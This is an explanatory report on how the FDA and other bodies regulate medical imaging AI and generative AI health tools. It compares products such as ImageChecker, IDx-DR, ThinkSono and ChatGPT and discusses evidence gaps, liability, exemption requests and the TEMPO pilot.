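The Chamber also objects to the comparison with doctors. It argues that "competency" implies a general, human-like ability, and that the FDA should test each device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform. A doctor who passes an exam on one group of cases can often handle a related case sensibly, but a model with the same score may fail on it in ways an examiner would not expect. The FDA's proposal is closer to the Chamber's than the word "competency" suggests, because it would also test the finished device against its intended use.

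Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. A device that diagnoses and treats patients by itself could fall under both systems, or each regulator could expect the other to act.

Device makers normally derive their pass marks from a detailed statement of what the product must do. Lenz objects that the FDA does not explain how to write such a statement for software whose outputs vary and whose underlying model may keep changing. Lenz thinks this question should come before any discussion of how to test the software. For a drafting tool, the maker would first have to decide which findings every report must mention and which errors are never acceptable.

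#### Who is responsible for an error?

Healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

That is convincing for errors a hospital could not discover, such as a decline in performance after an update to the foundation model, but less so for a mistake a radiologist could have seen in the image. Even then, a company that sells its software by promising to halve reporting time has some responsibility for how carefully radiologists can check the drafts in the time that remains.

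Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience they don't always do so. She welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring. She also considers commercial chatbots, which are largely outside the paper's scope, one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader, of the patient group Generation Patient, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. Without it, a patient could upload an X-ray to a chatbot that has had none of the benchmark tests, clinical confirmation or years of monitoring that a hospital tool drafting a report on the same image could face.

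## Which uses reached the market first, and why

For medical images as a whole, clinical uses of AI reached the market before educational and informational ones. American clinics could buy software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, more than a decade before the first mole apps. Some cases do fit the common belief that educational and informational uses come first. For example, patients have been able to use general chatbots for years, while the FDA has yet to authorize a hospital tool that drafts radiology reports.

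### The products compared

Companies rarely publish the date of a device's first sale, so for most devices the table gives the date when a regulator allowed it.

| Product | Claimed use | On the market | Evidence before sale | Regulatory status | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker | Marking possible cancers on mammograms | June 1998 | Tests on selected mammograms | US premarket approval | Radiologist |
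| MelApp | Rating a mole's melanoma risk | 2011 | Inadequate, the FTC alleged | No FDA review | Nobody |
| IDx-DR | Detecting diabetic eye disease | April 2018 | Trial with 900 patients | De Novo | Nobody reads the image |
| Transpara | Scoring and marking mammograms | In use by April 2021 | Accuracy tests, with a randomized trial later | CE mark and 510(k) | Radiologist |
| ChatGPT | Answering questions on any subject | November 2022, health section in 2026 | No medical trial required | Outside FDA review | The user |
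| DermaSensor | Helping doctors decide on referrals | January 2024 (US) | Trial with 1,579 lesions | De Novo | Doctor |
| ThinkSono Guidance | Recording leg scans for a clinician | March 2024 (Europe), July 2026 (US) | Trials with 1,691 patients by US clearance | CE mark and 510(k) | Clinician reads every scan |
| ThinkSono AI Training | Learning to scan leg veins | April 2024 | None in the launch announcement | Not a device | A teacher, if there is one |
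| Tools that explain reports | Putting a report into plain words | No clear date | Mostly small studies | Depends on whether the tool interprets the result | A clinician or nobody |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafting chest X-ray reports | Not authorized by September 2026 | FDA review still to come | Breakthrough designation | Radiologist |

Among the clinical products, IDx-DR works most independently, and its maker had to produce strong evidence, while ImageChecker's maker could rely on a radiologist to look again. MelApp and ChatGPT do not fit this pattern, because their makers did not have to run a trial even though only the user is there to question the answer.

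The evidence required before sale depends more on what the maker says the product is for than on what the product does. MelApp and DermaSensor both assess whether a skin lesion is worrying, but only DermaSensor's maker presented its product to the FDA as a diagnostic device. Neither maker had to show before sale that its product helped patients live longer or stay healthier.

### Where educational uses came first

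ThinkSono's American launches best fit the belief that training products reach the market first, since its training app went on sale there more than two years before Guidance. In Europe the order was reversed. ThinkSono (2024) announced the CE mark for Guidance on 14 March 2024, nearly six weeks before it launched the training app.

Generative AI also fits the pattern, but less closely. By September 2026, ChatGPT had been available for nearly four years, and the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device. But ChatGPT is a general product that people also use for health questions, not one that OpenAI first sold for medical education before developing a clinical version.

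Skin-cancer software does not clearly show that educational uses reached the market before diagnostic ones. MelApp went on sale in 2011, 13 years before the FDA authorized DermaSensor, but the agency approved MelaFind, an imaging device for dermatologists, in November of that same year. The mole apps were also described as educational in their disclaimers, but people used them to assess their own moles. Of these products, only ThinkSono's app was designed for teaching and clearly came first, and it did so only in the United States.

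### What the FDA's list contains

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the total for September 2026. About 76% of the entries are in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) analysed the 1,430 authorizations from 1995 to the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances.

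| Period | Authorizations | Share in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 35.7% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 62.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 85.5% |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 77.5% |

"Radiology" here means the FDA panel responsible for the device, so it includes products such as ThinkSono Guidance that do not interpret images. Nobody keeps a similar list of educational software, so the number of products in the two markets cannot be compared. But the list does show that clinical image analysis did not have to wait for educational products to reach the market first.

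#### How many devices have strong evidence?

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

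These figures are probably too low. The researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that the summaries did not mention or that began after clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a broader measure for 691 devices cleared by 2023. Of the 305 whose summaries explained how the makers collected their data, 53 had at least some data from prospective studies, which are planned before the data are collected. That is 17% of the 305 and 8% of all 691. The summaries described only six randomized trials.

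A trial of patient outcomes would make little sense for some of these products, such as software that helps a nurse record a usable scan, which can reasonably be judged on the scan's quality. The shortage of evidence matters more for software marketed as helping doctors find disease, as the failure of computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms showed.

### Why the first clinical products were narrow

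Radiology had several advantages for developers. Lee and Youn note that hospitals digitized their images early, that large sets of labelled images were available, and that finding an abnormality on an image is a well-defined task. Companies that made scanners could also add AI to equipment their customers owned. The odds of getting a device authorized outside radiology were about five times as high for start-ups as for large established companies, which suggests that the established companies stayed close to their existing business.

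A narrow claim is also easier to test than a claim to read the whole image. Keeping a radiologist involved made the claim even more modest, because the maker did not have to prove that the software was safe on its own. Once the FDA had authorized one such product, the 510(k) route gave other companies an incentive to make the same kind of claim.

This last explanation does not apply to ImageChecker, which went through premarket approval and had no earlier product to copy. Its role was probably modest mainly because the technology of the 1990s made far too many false marks to work without a radiologist.

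### How generative AI developers avoided device rules

Most generative AI tools in health care skirt FDA regulation, Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive. Companies have concentrated on administrative tools that streamline a clinic's work or help it follow up on established guidelines. She expects many companies to stick to these tools until the FDA explains what evidence it wants, because no one really wants to go first.

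Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, took a similar approach in 2024 when it added generative AI to a consumer product. The feature gives users personal wellness recommendations based on their glucose readings. Dexcom said the feature did not require an FDA submission before launch.

Marketing a product as administrative or for general wellness is proper if it really is one of those things. It also makes business sense. A company can sell software that drafts appointment letters this year, while a company whose software drafts radiology reports has to work out how to test open-ended text and has no authorized product to compare it with.

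The FDA's January 2026 guidance let developers offer more software without following device rules, but only certain kinds. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) notes that the agency dropped two examples of regulated software from the guidance. One used patients' records to identify possible opioid addiction, and the other recommended a specific chemotherapy drug. Both would now presumably qualify for enforcement discretion. Software that analyses a medical image still would not, so developers have more freedom to build tools that work from a radiologist's report than from the scan.

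Aidoc has chosen the regulated route for First Read, its tool for drafting radiology reports, described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The company's chief executive told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. An established company can say this more easily than a start-up that could run out of money during a long review.

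### What else decides the order?

Device rules delayed ThinkSono Guidance in the United States, but the FDA's review accounts for only a small part of the gap between the two products' launches. Before applying, ThinkSono had to run trials, including an American one with 594 patients at five sites. In March 2024 the company said it had raised only about £5 million since it was founded, so raising money may also have taken time.

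#### Payment

Few radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography until Medicare paid more for it, which shows how much payment can affect a product's use once it is on the market. The switch from film to digital mammography probably increased CAD use too.

Insurance payment can also discourage research. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that American insurers often cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they benefit patients, and that investors in start-ups value FDA clearance more than such evidence. A company with limited funds then has little reason to pay for a trial that could produce a disappointing result.

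However, some digital health technologies have often struggled to get reimbursement even after FDA authorization, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). Educational products do not depend on reimbursement. Users bought MelApp themselves, and medical schools can pay for ultrasound training from their teaching budgets.

#### Data, hospital systems and demand

Much of general chatbots' medical knowledge comes from training on ordinary text. Developers of a nodule detector need scans with reliable diagnoses, which they usually have to get from hospitals. This difference in training data would have given chatbots an advantage in answering health questions even without device rules.

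Hospitals are also slow to buy detection tools. A tool has to receive images from the scanner and send its results to the radiologist's screen, staff need training, and someone has to decide what happens when the software fails. ThinkSono's training app needed none of this, because people who already owned a Butterfly probe could download it from Apple's App Store.

Health services do not always buy devices that are approved for sale. Health Technology Wales' *Artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound* (2026) concluded that more evidence was needed before it could recommend the technology for detecting leg-vein clots. The Guidance system had by then held its European CE mark for almost two years. Similarly, FDA authorization did not bring IDx-DR into wide use in American eye screening.

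A patient with a worrying report at night can open a chatbot they already use for other things, without waiting for a hospital to sign a contract or an insurer to approve a payment. This easy access probably explains more of the growth in health questions to chatbots than any gap in device law does.

### Who is liable for an error?

Courts have decided few cases about imaging AI, so lawyers mostly apply older rules on negligence and defective products. The answers differ between countries and, within the United States, between states.

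If a radiologist and a detection tool both miss a cancer, the patient will usually sue the radiologist or the hospital for negligence. The main question is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the cancer. Saying that the tool marked nothing is a weak defence if its instructions tell radiologists to read the whole image themselves.

The patient may also sue the maker over a defect. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most such claims under state law against makers of devices with premarket approval. Most imaging AI has 510(k) clearance instead, which generally does not give the maker that protection.

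An autonomous device reads the image without a radiologist, so more of the responsibility falls on its maker. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and insure themselves against it. IDx said it would take on that liability. A clinic could still be liable for its own mistakes, such as sending a patient home after IDx-DR rejected the photographs.

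The maker of an educational product is harder to sue than the maker of a diagnostic one. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to two readers who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A quiz on old X-rays is much like that book. If a student learns a wrong answer from it and misreads a patient's X-ray years later, the patient would sue the doctor or hospital, and would struggle to trace the error to the quiz.

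An app that assesses a user's mole is less like a book, because it gives each person a specific answer. American courts have started to consider whether chatbots are products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but did not decide who was at fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make European law clearer by expressly covering software, whether or not it is a medical device. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. A disclaimer will not remove the maker's liability.

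Liability, like device rules, has probably pushed developers toward aids for radiologists and away from autonomous diagnosis. A company that sells an aid shares the risk with professionals who already have insurance, while one that sells autonomous diagnosis takes on much more of it.

### Is the gap in requirements proportionate?

Some developers think the requirements for clinical AI are too strict. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review, including tools that detect or help diagnose disease and tools that put urgent scans first. The exemption would have benefited companies that already had clearance for a similar product. Harrison.ai complained that current policies are "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI" and limit access to the technology (Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm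 asks FDA to exempt certain devices*).

The ACR, which represents American radiologists, asked its members for their views. They consistently said that patient safety should remain the FDA's highest priority, although they expected most manufacturers to act in good faith.

The FDA refused the exemption request on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey reports that the agency also said clearance of one device does not prove a company is competent to develop another. The agency suggested that companies agree in advance with the FDA on a plan for product changes, which can spare them a new application for each update.

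The eight eye-screening systems that Rudnicka and colleagues tested differed widely in how many false alarms they raised, which supports the FDA's position on variable performance. However, the FDA authorized 331 AI devices in 2025, so it is hard to argue that 510(k) review keeps narrow imaging aids off the market.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue, by contrast, that 510(k) clearance is too easy, because a device can be compared with an earlier one that also lacked good evidence. They cite a study of 950 AI devices in which 6% were associated with a recall, and nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance. A recall does not necessarily mean that patients were harmed, but early recalls suggest that some faults could have been found before sale.

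Both sides need to know how well a review separates good products from bad ones. Suppose ten companies have new detection tools. Eight would each lead to 100 earlier diagnoses a year, and the other two would each delay 500 because radiologists would trust them too much. A six-month review of all ten means 400 patients miss an earlier diagnosis. If the FDA stops the two bad tools, it prevents 1,000 delayed diagnoses a year. If it can't identify them, the review only causes delay. As CAD showed, a stricter process is not enough unless it tests how people use the product.

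#### Do strict rules push risk elsewhere?

Levy Friedman's account suggests that some developers choose unregulated products because they do not want to be the first to go through an uncertain regulatory process. This does not show that device rules created the risks of chatbots. Report-drafting tools are for radiologists, so patients would still ask ChatGPT about their scans even if the FDA approved those tools.

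The rules can also be unfair to companies that go through a full review. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood-pressure estimates made the product a medical device. That same month, the agency cleared a rival, now called the Hilo Band, after a full 510(k) review. Six months later, the agency's revised wellness policy let some wristbands estimate blood pressure without one. Honigman expects this to frustrate companies that had already gone through the stricter process. Other companies may decide to wait for looser rules instead of seeking clearance.

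Some people do not want looser rules for consumer products. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* describes two papers in the medical journal JAMA that suggest low-risk digital health technology may need more scrutiny.

The gap in safety requirements is easiest to defend for a student quiz with known answers, where a wrong answer rarely reaches a patient, and hardest for a chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital. Making it easier to sell radiology software would not close the gap for chatbots. To do that, regulators would have to judge chatbots by what people use them for, as well as by what their makers claim.

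### TEMPO puts use before proof

Normally, a company collects evidence, gets authorization and then tries to persuade insurers to pay. The FDA is testing a different order in its TEMPO pilot, where it chooses not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while the company collects data from patients already using the device.

The FDA pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and rewards measurable improvements in patients' health. Together, they let a company start selling sooner and give it a way to get paid. FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It will consider the risk to patients, whether they can reasonably expect to benefit, and how the company will collect its data.

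Dexcom became the first participant in FDA's TEMPO pilot on 22 July 2026, with a programme that gives people advice based on their glucose readings and helps screen for diabetes. Its purpose is more medical than that of the wellness advice Dexcom launched in 2024. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the chosen devices are for the purposes being tested.

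When the FDA announced the pilot, Morgan Lewis said it lacked concrete detail about what companies would gain. The quality of the evidence is also uncertain. If patients' blood sugar improves while they use a device, the company will need a comparison group to show that the device caused the improvement.

TEMPO covers chronic conditions such as diabetes, joint problems and depression. It was not designed for imaging, where the approach would be harder to use. A doctor can see within a few months whether a patient's blood sugar has fallen, and can change the treatment if it hasn't, but a missed lung cancer can take much longer to be discovered.
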